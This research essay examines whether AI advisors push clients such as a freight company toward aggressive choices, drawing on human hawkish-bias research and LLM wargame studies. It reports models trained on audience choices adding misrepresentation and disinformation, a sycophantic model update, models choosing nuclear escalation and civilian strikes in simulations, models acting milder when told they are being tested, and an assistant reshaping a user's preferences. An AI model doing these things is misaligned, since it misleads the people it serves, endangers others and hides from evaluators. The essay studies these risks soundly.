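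The harms also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, the trained models were still chosen more often. On average, misrepresentation and populist language rose again, while disinformation in the election task did not change. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly.

The measure of disinformation is crude because GPT-4o counted any number that was not in the source. This includes harmless numbers and misses false claims that contain no number. GPT-4o's labels mostly matched human labels on 100 examples, but this shows only that it applied the definition correctly.

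El and Zou tested one case with real people, who preferred the trained model's writing. The 38 participants saw pairs of product descriptions by Llama, one written before training and one after training with the second method. In 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), they said the trained model's description would make them more likely to buy, almost exactly the share it won in the simulation. But participants couldn't inspect the products, so they had little chance to notice and punish a false claim. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish false claims.

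### From sales pitches to advice

El and Zou's models wrote persuasive text, whereas an advisor is supposed to help its principal decide. Their finding applies best when a client compares two recommendations and picks one before seeing how either turns out. An advisor trained on such choices could learn to include whatever makes a recommendation attractive, such as an invented figure for how many accidents an AI hiring system prevents. The finding applies less well when a client keeps using the advisor and can check its earlier predictions.

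The experiment also does not show that the winning advice would be aggressive. To find out, researchers could have a model advise simulated company heads on whether to match a rival's shorter trial period, in cases where the facts favour waiting. They would train the model on the recommendations the company heads prefer, then check whether it recommends matching more often than before. They would then repeat the training with company heads who choose only after learning how each recommendation turned out. If the model became more aggressive in the first version but not in the second, the cause would be that the company heads in the first version chose before learning the outcomes.

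Providers sometimes act on what users like, as OpenAI did when it released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. But OpenAI withdrew that update within days. Conlon and Schwardmann found no demand for more sycophancy, and they also report that leading models are not becoming more sycophantic over time. If providers copied every trait that pleased users in the short run, sycophancy should have been among the first to grow.

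### When competition protects the client

Competition can also improve advice, even if every advisor is biased. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, give the example of a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each system's objective rewards both good patient outcomes and prescriptions of its sponsor's drugs. Since a sale for one company is a lost sale for another, these biases cancel out when averaged across all the companies, leaving the doctor's own aim of helping patients.

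Collina and colleagues assume that some weighted average of the advisors' aims comes close to the client's. In one version of their model, providers first set their advisors' behavior, and the client then uses only the advisor that she calculates would serve her best on average. They prove that in equilibrium, when no provider can gain by changing only its own advisor, she does about as well as she would with a perfectly aligned advisor. A provider that pushed its own interests too hard would lose her to a competitor.

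The averaging works for some of the freight company's decisions. If three providers each want her to buy their own hiring system, their biases cancel like those of the drug companies. But all three earn more if she automates hiring than if she keeps her safety manager. Suppose that

provider's aim = client's benefit + s × share of work automated,

where s is 1 for one provider, 2 for another and 3 for the third. Any weighted average of these still has a value of s between 1 and 3, so no mixture of the three matches her own aim. The same applies to racing if every provider sells more when its customers hurry to keep up with one another.

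The experiments in the paper don't test a shared bias of this kind. In one, Collina and colleagues wrote a prompt describing how to judge ethical scenarios and made 100 rephrased versions of it. The best weighted combination of the versions' judgments came much closer to the original prompt's judgments than any single version did. Rephrasing a prompt produces errors in different directions, which tend to cancel. The preference for AI-assisted hiring that Guey and colleagues found in all ten of their models would not cancel.

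A client also has to know how well she would do with each advisor, and the arguments for aggressive selection and protective competition differ most on this point. For pricing, she can give each advisor last month's loads and compare its quotes with what customers paid, but she can't run the same test on a decision to match her rival, because she will make it once and won't learn what would have happened otherwise.

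*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) studies a similar market in which many users want different things. It compares advisors that treat everyone alike with advisors that adapt to each user's account. Personalisation could help a cautious client get cautious advice from a provider whose other customers are bolder, but she would still need to judge which advisor serves her best.

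### Reputation, repeat custom and cautious buyers

Reputation protects clients when they learn whether advice was right. *Cheap talk and credibility* reports that people gave low credibility ratings to advisors who had been confident and wrong. But when feedback was unavailable or costly, people trusted confident advisors and were less likely to check confident advice. An advisor that oversells automatic pricing would therefore lose credibility within weeks, but it could oversell automatic hiring for years without losing credibility.

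Repeat business gives a provider a reason to care how its clients do in later years, since a bankrupt client stops paying. The strength of that reason depends on whether clients blame the advisor for their losses. A company that expanded too fast on an AI advisor's recommendation may instead blame the economy, or a rival that expanded at the same time.

Large institutions can more easily notice a bad policy because they can pool results. A single freight company following the earlier policy, which gains $100,000 in most years and loses $1.5 million in one year out of ten, would often need several years to discover the danger. An insurer covering 100 such companies would see about ten large losses in the first year, and could charge more to companies that used the advisor or refuse to cover them. A bank that lends to many freight companies could do the same. Insurers and banks also have reason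 to prefer caution because they bear much of the loss when aggression fails but receive little of the gain when it succeeds.

Pooling risk works only if companies have their bad years at different times. If 100 companies automate hiring with the same system, a fault in it could harm all of them in the same year, and until then the insurer's records would show only successes.

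## Hawkish bias among human national-security advisers

National-security advisers help leaders decide how hard to press an opponent whose intentions are uncertain, a question much like the freight company's about its rival. Unlike banks that advise on takeovers, which often earn a fee that depends on the outcome, these advisers usually have no such fee. Their advice can lead to too much aggression even if nobody profits from it, because an adviser may lean toward force or the leader may give arguments for force too much weight.

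### What the claim about hawks says

In *Hawkish Biases*, Kahneman and Renshon (2009) use "hawkish" for a tendency toward suspicion, hostility and aggression during a conflict, and toward less trust and cooperation when the two sides try to settle it. Kahneman, a psychologist, and Renshon, a political scientist, listed the errors of judgment that psychologists had discovered over several decades and noticed that nearly all of them would favour hawks in a conflict, although most of the experiments that revealed these errors had nothing to do with conflict.

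Kahneman and Renshon's "Why Hawks Win" asks readers to imagine a leader who hears from a hawk and a dove. It argues that common biases will make the hawk's arguments "more persuasive than they deserve to be", but not that the hawk is always wrong or that all suspicion is unfounded. For example, suppose an impartial observer would side with the hawk in 40 of 100 disputes, and leaders do so in 55. Bias then accounts for 15 of the hawk's wins, and the hawk deserved to win the other 40.

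### Four biases and the experiments behind them

People tend to overrate their abilities, their control over events and their prospects. Psychologists call this positive illusions. In a 2006 experiment by Johnson, McDermott and colleagues, players led imaginary countries through six rounds of a war game, in which they could negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing each round. Before the game, most players ranked themselves too high against the others. Those who attacked without provocation were especially likely to be overconfident, though this link was statistically significant only for men. If two rivals each think they have a 65% chance of winning, their estimates add up to 130%, and both may prefer fighting to a fair settlement.

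People also give too much weight to character and too little to circumstances when they explain what others do. In a 1967 study by Jones and Harris, people read essays for or against Fidel Castro and estimated what the writers really thought. Readers who knew that the writer had been assigned a side still inferred that the writer believed it, almost as strongly as readers who thought the writer had chosen freely. People make the opposite error when a distrusted rival behaves well, and put the behaviour down to circumstances. A hawk can therefore say that the rival attacked because it is hostile and made peace because it had no choice.

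The third bias is a tendency to gamble when every option looks like a loss. Most people prefer a 90% chance of losing $1,000 to a certain loss of $900, although the average loss is the same. With gains, a large majority do the opposite and prefer a certain $850 to a 90% chance of $1,000, which is worth $900 on average. A leader who is losing a war may fight on for the same reason, because surrender makes the loss certain. Kahneman and Renshon cite a study that found most companies took more risks when they were losing money or missing their targets.

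Finally, people discount an offer because a rival made it. Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) showed Israeli Jews a real peace plan that the Israeli government had written. Participants rated it lower when told it came from the Palestinians. As in other paired tests, the changed detail may be relevant. A rival knows its own interests and may have hidden something in the plan, so some wariness is sensible. Kahneman and Renshon accept this, and argue only that leaders will be warier than an unbiased observer.

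### Objections to the claim

Matthew Continetti of *The Weekly Standard* objected that doves show the same biases as often as hawks do. According to Opinio Juris' *Why Hawks (Almost Always) Win*, he argued that doves take docility at face value just as hawks take hostility at face value. The writer Matthew Yglesias sided with Kahneman and Renshon, arguing that most decisions to go to war have been mistakes for at least one side. But a mistaken war doesn't show that bias caused the mistake, and counting wars leaves out mistaken decisions to avoid war.

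Continetti's objection is partly right. People attribute the good actions of those they like to good character, so the attribution error would make a leader too trusting toward a friendly state. The error favours hawks once distrust exists, as it usually does between rivals. Willingness to gamble also depends on the starting point, since people who see themselves as ahead become cautious. Kahneman and Renshon answer that both sides can feel they are losing. A country that captures territory soon sees it as its own, while the country that lost it still sees it as stolen, so both see a compromise as a loss.

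The 1930s fit the theory poorly. Many politicians excused Hitler's actions as a reaction to the harsh terms that the Treaty of Versailles had imposed on Germany after the First World War. They blamed circumstances when his character was the better explanation. Kahneman and Renshon concede that more suspicion would have been right. The case shows that the biases don't decide every dispute and that a hawkish conclusion can be correct, but their claim allows for both. If such cases were as common as cases of excessive suspicion, that would be evidence against the claim, but nobody has counted them.

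The experiments may also be weak evidence about governments. Students choosing between gambles risk much less than ministers do, and Kahneman and Renshon themselves call it unreasonable to expect such choices to predict how leaders wage war. Experience also reduces some biases. People who often traded sports memorabilia, for example, were less prone to overvalue what they owned, but professional financial analysts were as overconfident as students when forecasting in their own field. Governments also decide in groups, where one person's error might cancel another's.

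### Whether groups correct their members

Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, tested whether groups are less hawkishly biased than individuals. They ran three large experiments on the tendencies to discount a rival's offers, seek risk when facing losses, and see harm as intended. Groups were as biased as individuals. Groups with one member in charge did not differ significantly from groups of equals. Diverse groups were about as biased as uniform ones and slightly more likely to end in disagreement.

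Carly Wayne, one of the co-authors, told the Harvard Gazette that the work challenges the idea of groups as a panacea (*Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call*, 2022). These biases push most members of a group the same way, so they don't cancel out, and the same is true of a bias that several AI advisors share. The freight company's head would therefore gain little protection from putting her decision about the rival to a board whose members all feel the company is losing ground.

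Unlike the experiment's groups, cabinet members have long careers and settled views on the use of force, and a real leader can choose whom to listen to. To learn whether advisers matter under those conditions, researchers need records of what the advisers said.

### What presidents heard from hawks and doves

For *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024) collected records of 2,685 meetings between US presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Of these, 791 were formal meetings of the National Security Council, the president's main forum for foreign policy, and the rest were informal. They divided the records into 104,504 uninterrupted statements by 1,134 people.

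Jost and colleagues needed to measure how hawkish each person was without relying on what the person said in the meetings, since that was one of the things they wanted to explain. They used Cold War surveys in which members of the foreign-policy elite answered 15 questions on topics such as containing communism by force and whether the American effort in Vietnam had been too limited. The surveys also recorded each respondent's party, education, sex, decade of birth, and military and diplomatic experience. Jost and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the answers from these facts, then applied it to the biographies of the people in the meetings. They adjusted the scores because Democrats had been the more hawkish party early in the Cold War.

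On the resulting scale from 0 to 1, Admiral Arthur Radford, Eisenhower's senior military adviser, scored 0.72 and Eisenhower scored 0.38. The method relies only on biography, so it would rate a dovish admiral as a hawk. Random errors of this kind usually make a real link look weaker than it is.

The meetings were substantive. In a closely read sample, about a third of the presidents' statements asked for information or advice, and 64% of the meetings contained some debate. In another sample, of 425 meetings, advisers at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72% more likely to recommend force or conflict than those at the 20th. The most hawkish speakers also used fewer words about diplomacy than the most dovish, by an amount equal to 73% of the average. An adviser's leaning can therefore affect what a leader thinks about before anyone makes a recommendation.

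### From advice to decisions

The presidents made 950 decisions about adversaries in these meetings. Of these, 702 were conflictual, ranging from threats to the use of force, and 248 were cooperative. For each meeting, Jost and colleagues averaged the advisers' hawkishness, giving more weight to those who spoke more often. They then estimated

expected number of conflictual decisions = exp(a + 2.98 × advisers' hawkishness + other terms),

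where the other terms include the president's own hawkishness, the topics discussed, the departments represented and recent challenges to the United States. If the advisers' average rises by 0.1, which is about a quarter of the distance between the most dovish and the most hawkish meetings, the number of conflictual decisions rises by about 35%. The standard error allows anything from about 12% to 62%. Over the whole range, the expected number goes from 14 per 100 meetings to 42.

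The president's own hawkishness showed no clear link with these decisions. This is surprising, but the records cover only eight presidents, which is too few to rule out a link.

The link with advisers could be misleading if presidents who already want a confrontation surround themselves with hawks. Jost and colleagues checked for this in several ways:

- **Appointments:** Hawkishness varied at least five times as much within administrations as between them, which it would not if presidents simply hired people like themselves. The link was about as strong when the researchers compared only meetings under the same president.
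- **Rejected candidates:** A draft of the paper, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2023), also looked at people whom presidents had considered for senior posts but passed over. Those who got the jobs were not systematically closer to the president in hawkishness.
- **Invitations:** A president might call in the hawks once he has decided to act. The researchers therefore set the meetings aside and counted the military disputes that began in each of 501 months. Disputes were more frequent when the holders of the top security posts were more hawkish, whoever had been in the room.

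These checks make it unlikely that advisers merely echoed the president. But the evidence is still observational, and a worsening international situation could lead a president both to appoint hawks and to confront an adversary. Also, 417 of the 950 decisions come from the administration of Eisenhower, who relied on formal meetings more than most presidents did.

*No Substitute for Experience* (Saunders 2017) examines how the balance of experience between leaders and advisers affects decisions. Jost and colleagues tested whether hawkish advisers had less influence when the president was more experienced than they were, and found no significant difference. They expect advisers to have less influence under a dictator who punishes dissent or a leader who refuses to listen.

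### An adviser's leaning and a listener's bias

The meeting records are evidence of how an adviser's leaning affects decisions. When a hawk replaces a dove, the leader hears different facts and recommendations, and more often chooses conflict. Kahneman and Renshon's claim is about the listener, who may give the hawk too much credit even when both advisers argue equally well. Jost and colleagues' measure can't detect this because it gives equal weight to a hawk and a dove who spoke equally often. Researchers could use the same records to test whether adding a hawk to a meeting moved decisions further than adding an equally strong dove. A larger effect from hawks still wouldn't prove bias, because they might have had the better case.

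The distinction matters for AI advisors because correcting an advisor's leaning leaves the listener's bias in place. Suppose a neutral AI advisor presents the cases for matching the rival's three-month trial and for keeping the longer one. Judged fairly, the case for matching has a strength of 5 and the case for keeping the longer trial has a strength of 6. If the head of the freight company overrates the case for matching by 30%, she scores it 6.5 and shortens the trial. If the advisor also exaggerated that case by 30%, the two errors would multiply and she would score it about 8.5.

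All four biases could affect her judgment. She may think her company is better than others at installing new systems. She may see the rival's shorter trial as an attack on her business, when the rival shortened it because its bank demanded quick savings. If she has been losing customers, she may take a gamble she would have refused a year earlier. And if the rival proposes a minimum trial period for the whole industry, she may assume it is a trick.

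Another bias on Kahneman and Renshon's list shows why a balanced summary may not produce a balanced decision. In the 1970s Israel debated whether to return the Sinai Peninsula, which it had captured in 1967, to Egypt. Hawks could say that the land would certainly help if war broke out. Doves could say only that returning it would make war less likely, which sounds feebler. But

chance of losing a war = chance of war × chance of losing if war comes.

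Suppose that if Israel keeps the Sinai, it has a 40% chance of war and a 10% chance of losing that war. If it returns the Sinai, the chance of war falls to 10%, but the chance of losing a war rises to 20%. Returning the land therefore halves the overall chance of defeat, from 4% to 2%. People tend to ignore the chance of war and compare only the 10% and 20% chances of losing one. Israel did return the Sinai, and Kahneman and Renshon think the decades of peace that followed strongly suggest the hawks were wrong. The head of the freight company could make the same error if she focuses on how much a new system would help once shippers sign long contracts and ignores how likely they are to sign.

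An experiment could measure the listener's bias directly. Researchers would give the same balanced summary and stated aims to managers competing with a rival and to outsiders asked to choose on the company's behalf. If the managers matched the rival in 60% of cases and the outsiders in 45%, the advice couldn't explain the difference. The difference would indicate bias only if the managers had no private information that justified a bolder choice.

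Warning people about the bias may not help much. Students who had learned about the attribution error still made it, and people who spent several minutes thinking about other players' motives in a computer game became more suspicious of them. An AI advisor might do better to work out the overall chances for the person it advises, as in the Sinai example, so that she doesn't have to weigh a vivid certainty against a vague possibility.

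## Whether language models counsel escalation

If hawkish advisers make conflict more likely, a hawkish language model in an adviser's place could do the same. Armed forces are already building AI systems for this role. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists US defence projects such as Thunderforge, which is meant to draft operations plans and simulate possible courses of action.

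Most researchers have tested models playing a country's leader in a simulation, rather than advising one. A player tries to do well under the rules of the game, but the person an advisor serves may have other aims. A model could therefore play aggressively and still advise caution.

### Models playing national leaders

Rivera and colleagues reported an early test of this kind in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In each simulation, one model played eight invented nations for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested, which are now long out of date, escalated at first, often suddenly and unpredictably. GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on human feedback, escalated most.

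In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) rebuilt the game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and tried two simple changes. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, cut the average escalation score by 48%. Telling each nation to write private thoughts about de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57%. The nations still escalated over the 14 days, but their final scores were about 40% lower than before the changes.

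This shows that users can easily make a model milder, and they could presumably make it more aggressive just as easily. Elbaum and Panter didn't measure whether the nations achieved their objectives, so the result doesn't show that the milder decisions were better.

Newer models also escalated in a harder game. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games. Each turn, both leaders secretly chose from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, smaller ones meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the game sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more violent one to simulate accidents.

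Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model chose one. Under pressure the models sometimes reduced the violence, but the mildest option they chose was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of their choices. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions hard for models to choose, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game's design may also be responsible. Every match ended with a winner, so a concession brought a model closer to losing, whereas two real states can both gain from a compromise.

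GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. It lost all four matches against the other models without a deadline, but won six of eight with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

### Models asked for a recommendation

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing advice in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They told eight models that they were advisors on nuclear decisions and asked them to recommend one of several actions. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 concerned escalation in a crisis and the rest concerned arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the real countries in each scenario and asked every question five times, which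 produced about 380,000 responses.

In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The table shows how often five of the models gave some of these answers and how often they advised against cooperating on arms control.

| Model | No escalation | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Against arms control |
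|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 10% | 0% | 54% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55% | 8% | 0.7% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 11% | 1.9% | 69% |
| GLM-4.7 | 32% | 22% | 1.0% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 15% | under 0.01% | 44% |

All eight models almost never recommended using nuclear weapons, but they fairly often recommended threatening to use them. A model's hawkishness also depended on the question. Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often and usually opposed arms control. Every model recommended against a country building nuclear weapons at least 99% of the time.

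The arms-control figures may make the models look more hawkish than they are, because the only choices were to cooperate or not. Jensen and colleagues repeated a few of the questions with "None of the above" as an extra option. The models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control responses, and each time they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Some of the original answers counted as opposing a treaty may therefore have been objections only to its terms.

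A single answer is weak evidence of what a model usually recommends. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The two models that recommended nuclear options most often, GLM and DeepSeek, were also the least consistent.

### Why the studies disagree

The role a model is given can't by itself explain why models look restrained in one study and reckless in another. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) also cast models as advisors, and several recommended a nuclear strike nearly every time. All three recent studies tested GPT-5.2, which makes their results easier to compare.

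| Study | GPT-5.2's role | Situation | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advisor | A real country in a crisis | Under 0.01% of responses |
| Payne, no deadline | Leader | A contest with a rival superpower | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Leader | The same kind of contest, with limited time | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Advisor | A board game against a rival that can't retaliate | 100% of runs in English |

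The rates aren't strictly comparable, because a game has many turns, giving a model many chances to use nuclear weapons. But the two advisor studies each involved a single decision, and their results are at opposite extremes.

Touchent designed the scenario so that launching guaranteed victory. It was the final round, and the rival had no nuclear weapons. The instructions said that the leadership expected to win, and they did not mention civilians. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. A model that recommends launching here is following its instructions in a game where nobody dies. The experiment is therefore more a test of whether a model will object to a ruthless goal than of whether it favors force when the goal is open.

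Some models objected to escalation, depending on the language. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of English runs and in no Japanese runs. Its reasoning in Japanese often mentioned harm to people, which was not in the prompt.

The available options matter as much as the instructions. In Payne (2025), *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, five models handled a maritime crisis, a border dispute and a conflict over a trade route. They could negotiate, match the rival's force or escalate. Negotiating always gained half a point, matching had a 50% chance of gaining one point, and escalating had a 25% chance of gaining two. The average gain was the same in each case:

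1 × 0.5 = 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

The models escalated in 1 of 720 valid decisions. When Payne presented the border dispute to them in French, they escalated in 12 of 245.

Payne took this as a sign that earlier warnings about escalation had been too simple. But escalating in this experiment increased risk without increasing the average gain, so even a slightly cautious decision-maker would avoid it. In the later nuclear game, a model could often win by escalating. The two results are compatible if models escalate when doing so seems advantageous.

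The 2025 study did find one of the biases Kahneman and Renshon describe in people, a willingness to gamble to avoid a loss. In the maritime crisis, the models matched the rival's force in 75% of decisions when the story was about preventing losses and 45% when it was about making gains. This pattern did not appear in the trade dispute.

A prompt's wording can change how a model weighs the facts. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 current models to act as a country's leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7. When the prompt began by saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3, and every model's rating went down. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 models' ratings without that sentence, but civilian casualties had the largest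 effect on 12 models' ratings when it was included.

The models may have behaved better because they detected that they were being tested, or may have treated the sentence as an instruction to put human values first. Either way, stating a test's purpose could make an advisor look milder than it will be in use. The sentences that Jensen and colleagues added had smaller effects. Telling the models that the country's survival was at stake and that some officials wanted a strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the share of nuclear recommendations for three of eight models, by at most 8 percentage points.

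### What would count as too hawkish

A model that recommends a threat in 20% of crises is too hawkish only if a threat is the right answer in fewer than 20% of them. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, explain why nobody can look up the right percentage. States hide what they want, and nobody can observe what would have happened after a different decision. Governments also pursue several aims at once, so defining success is partly a political choice.

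Some tests compare models with people. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, according to Jensen and colleagues' summary, and the models' answers shifted with changes to the scenario. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six models with groups of students in four crisis exercises. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54% of the time in the first round and 16 to 33% in the second. Both models and students chose more severe actions as the exercises went on.

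Students' answers are a weak standard for judging advice to governments, and even experts' answers are imperfect. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, partly because experts can disagree so sharply that a fair comparison would need a wide range of them. If human advisers are too hawkish, a model that matched them would be too hawkish as well.

One paired test swaps the country that the models advise. On average across all eight models, 31% of recommendations were nuclear when the models advised North Korea, compared with 10% when they advised the United States. The gap could reflect bias, but it could also reflect policies that the models associate with each country. For example, Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, while China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and models often cited that promise when advising China. A cleaner test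 would describe a country's forces and policies in full and then change only its name. Like other paired tests, it would detect only differences in how models treat countries.

Consistency is easier to measure than whether advice is right, but it is less informative. An advisor that changes its recommendation when asked again is unreliable, whatever the right answer is. However, Gemini was the most consistent model on the escalation questions and also recommended nuclear use most often.

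Some recommendations are wrong on any reasonable view, and testers can count those without knowing the best answer. Drinkall counted violations of the laws of war. In 90 simulated conflicts, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 all attacked some civilian targets, with Llama choosing 3.5 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.9. The models were acting as nations, but testers could also count how often an advisor recommends attacking civilian targets. This test would catch only the worst recommendations, since an advisor can push a country into a needless war without recommending such attacks.

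An advisor can be judged more precisely if the principal states her aims and the scenario gives the odds. Suppose she cares only about the average result, negotiating gains 0.5 for certain, and escalating gains 2 with probability p and otherwise nothing. Escalating is better when 2p is more than 0.5, so a good advisor should start recommending it when p passes 25%. An advisor that switches at 15% is too hawkish, because it gives up a certain 0.5 for an average of 0.3. One that waits until 40% is too cautious. Because the odds are given, this test would distinguish a taste for aggression from a mistaken estimate of the odds, though the advisor could still misjudge them in a real crisis.

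### From military crises to competing companies

A literature search found no test of what models advise a company or government to do in an AI race. The closest experiment has models as players. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven models run companies that chose each round between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. The company that had made the most progress when the race ended won a prize of 100, but it could then lose everything, with

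chance of losing everything = maximum risk × share of rounds played unsafely.

With a maximum risk of 60%, a winner that had played unsafely half the time faced a 30% chance of ending with nothing.

The models had no common strategy. Some played unsafely about equally often but responded quite differently to their opponents' moves and to being ahead or behind. A model could recite the rules correctly and still lose track of the state of the race, and describing the same game differently could change its choices. An aggressive move in such a game may therefore reflect confusion.

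Language models seem to be cautious in ordinary business decisions. In the merger negotiations in Payne's 2025 study, the models never chose the riskiest demand in 250 decisions, even when the story was about losses. But as in the military scenarios, the riskier options had no higher average gain. Romasanta and colleagues also found that models preferred collaboration, though only in an abstract choice.

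Whether the findings from military games apply to advice on racing is therefore untested, but they suggest which details could matter. The head of the freight company might tell her advisor that she has to beat her rival, that shippers will sign their contracts on Friday, and that she has been losing business all year. These details give the advisor an instruction to win, a deadline and a story about losses, each of which was associated with more aggressive choices in at least one military study. She might also ask only whether to match the rival's three-month trial, and leave out the option of proposing a minimum trial period for the whole industry.

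Researchers could test directly whether a model's hawkishness in military scenarios carries over to business by giving a border dispute and the freight company's decision the same odds and payoffs. Keeping the longer trial would earn a certain $50,000, and matching the rival would earn $200,000 with probability p and otherwise nothing, so the advice should again switch to matching when p passes 25%. If a model switched at 15% in both cases, its hawkishness would have carried over. If it switched at 15% for the border and 40% for the trial, the military results would be a poor guide to what it tells companies. The researchers could then add the deadline, the losses and the instruction to win one at a time, to see which ones change the switching point.

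## Whether an advisor that endorses delegation and racing can be intent-aligned

The head of the freight company might ask her advisor whether to let an AI system hire drivers and whether to match her rival's three-month trial. An advisor that recommends both could still be trying to help her. It may have misjudged the risks, or it may have explained them well and helped her do what she chose anyway. The optimistic argument that aligned advisors would protect their principals therefore depends on which advisors count as aligned.

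### Christiano's definition

The idea of intent alignment comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he called an AI aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He compared such an AI to a human assistant trying their hardest to do what their employer wants. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety, he gave the same definition and called it intent alignment.

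The definition concerns an AI's motives and leaves out its knowledge and ability. An aligned assistant can misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano's example is an AI that buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges. The AI is aligned because it was trying to do what the operator wants, and knowing more about the operator would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

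Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, supported this split between motivation and competence in the discussion of the post. He thought a system trying to help could make mistakes, but that these were much less likely to cause something like human extinction. Wei Dai objected that the split moves some urgent problems out of alignment and into competence, such as helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs. Christiano agreed that nobody should use a definition to decide which research matters most.

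Christiano called his definition extremely imprecise. It is unclear what "trying" means for an AI system, and he thought "what H wants" was even more problematic.

### Her request, her aims and her wishes on reflection

What the head of the freight company wants can mean at least three things. It can mean her present request, such as a timetable for dropping human approval of hiring in May. It can mean her settled aims, such as the lowest cost with no rise in accidents. It can also mean her wishes on reflection, which are what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and had time to think. She might then care a great deal about being able to return hiring decisions to people, although she has never listed that among her aims.

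An advisor that writes the timetable and adds nothing has done what she asked. An advisor trying to serve her aims would also tell her that a trial with ten drivers can't show whether the system is safe. One trying to serve what she would want on reflection would ask whether she could accept never getting the work back. If the advisor saw these problems and kept quiet, it was aligned with her request but not with her aims or with what she would want on reflection.

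Christiano's definition partly deals with this. An aligned AI would also try to follow its operator's wishes about whether and how to clarify her preferences. Before asking a question, it would weigh how important the decision is, how confident it is in its guess and how annoying the question would be. The advisor shouldn't interrupt her over a single price quote, but it should ask about her aims before helping to automate hiring. The definition doesn't settle what the advisor should do if she replies that she has thought about it enough and just wants the timetable.

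If intent alignment only means following the requests of the person being advised, it is easy to achieve but protects her very little. Her wishes on reflection would protect her better, but nobody can observe them, and an advisor that acts on them may overrule what she says. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of gradual disempowerment argued that such an AI also changes people by design, to make them wiser, so they are not fully in control and its developers have to get it right the first time.

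Shah expected a well-motivated system to realise that it should help people understand their values, and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they do. Dai answered that helping them is much harder than realising it should, and that what counts as reversible also depends on a person's values. If the freight company dismisses its safety manager, it can hire another, so the dismissal is reversible for an owner who only wants the post filled, but not for one who values the manager's twenty years of experience.

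### When the advisor changes what she wants

An advisor can also influence its principal's preferences, which makes it harder to say whether the advisor is doing what she wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about her health, and she ends up eating badly and feeling truly satisfied. She approves of this outcome, though it would have horrified her at the start.

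In another example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100. Over three steps the total is

−100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person's preferences can change only once. Such a system will always cause the change if it plans far enough ahead and the person would be more satisfied on average afterward.

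They compare eight ways of deciding which preferences an AI should serve, and find a fault in each.

| Preferences that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The AI gains by making the person easier to satisfy |
| Those the person has at the end | The AI can ignore everything the person wanted earlier |
| Those the person had at the start | The AI holds the person to views they may have outgrown |
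| Those the person would have developed without the AI | The AI can't help the person develop better ones |
| Those at each moment, if the AI may not influence them | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Those at this moment, looking only one step ahead | The AI is less capable and can still gain from clickbait |
| One set that somebody picks as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
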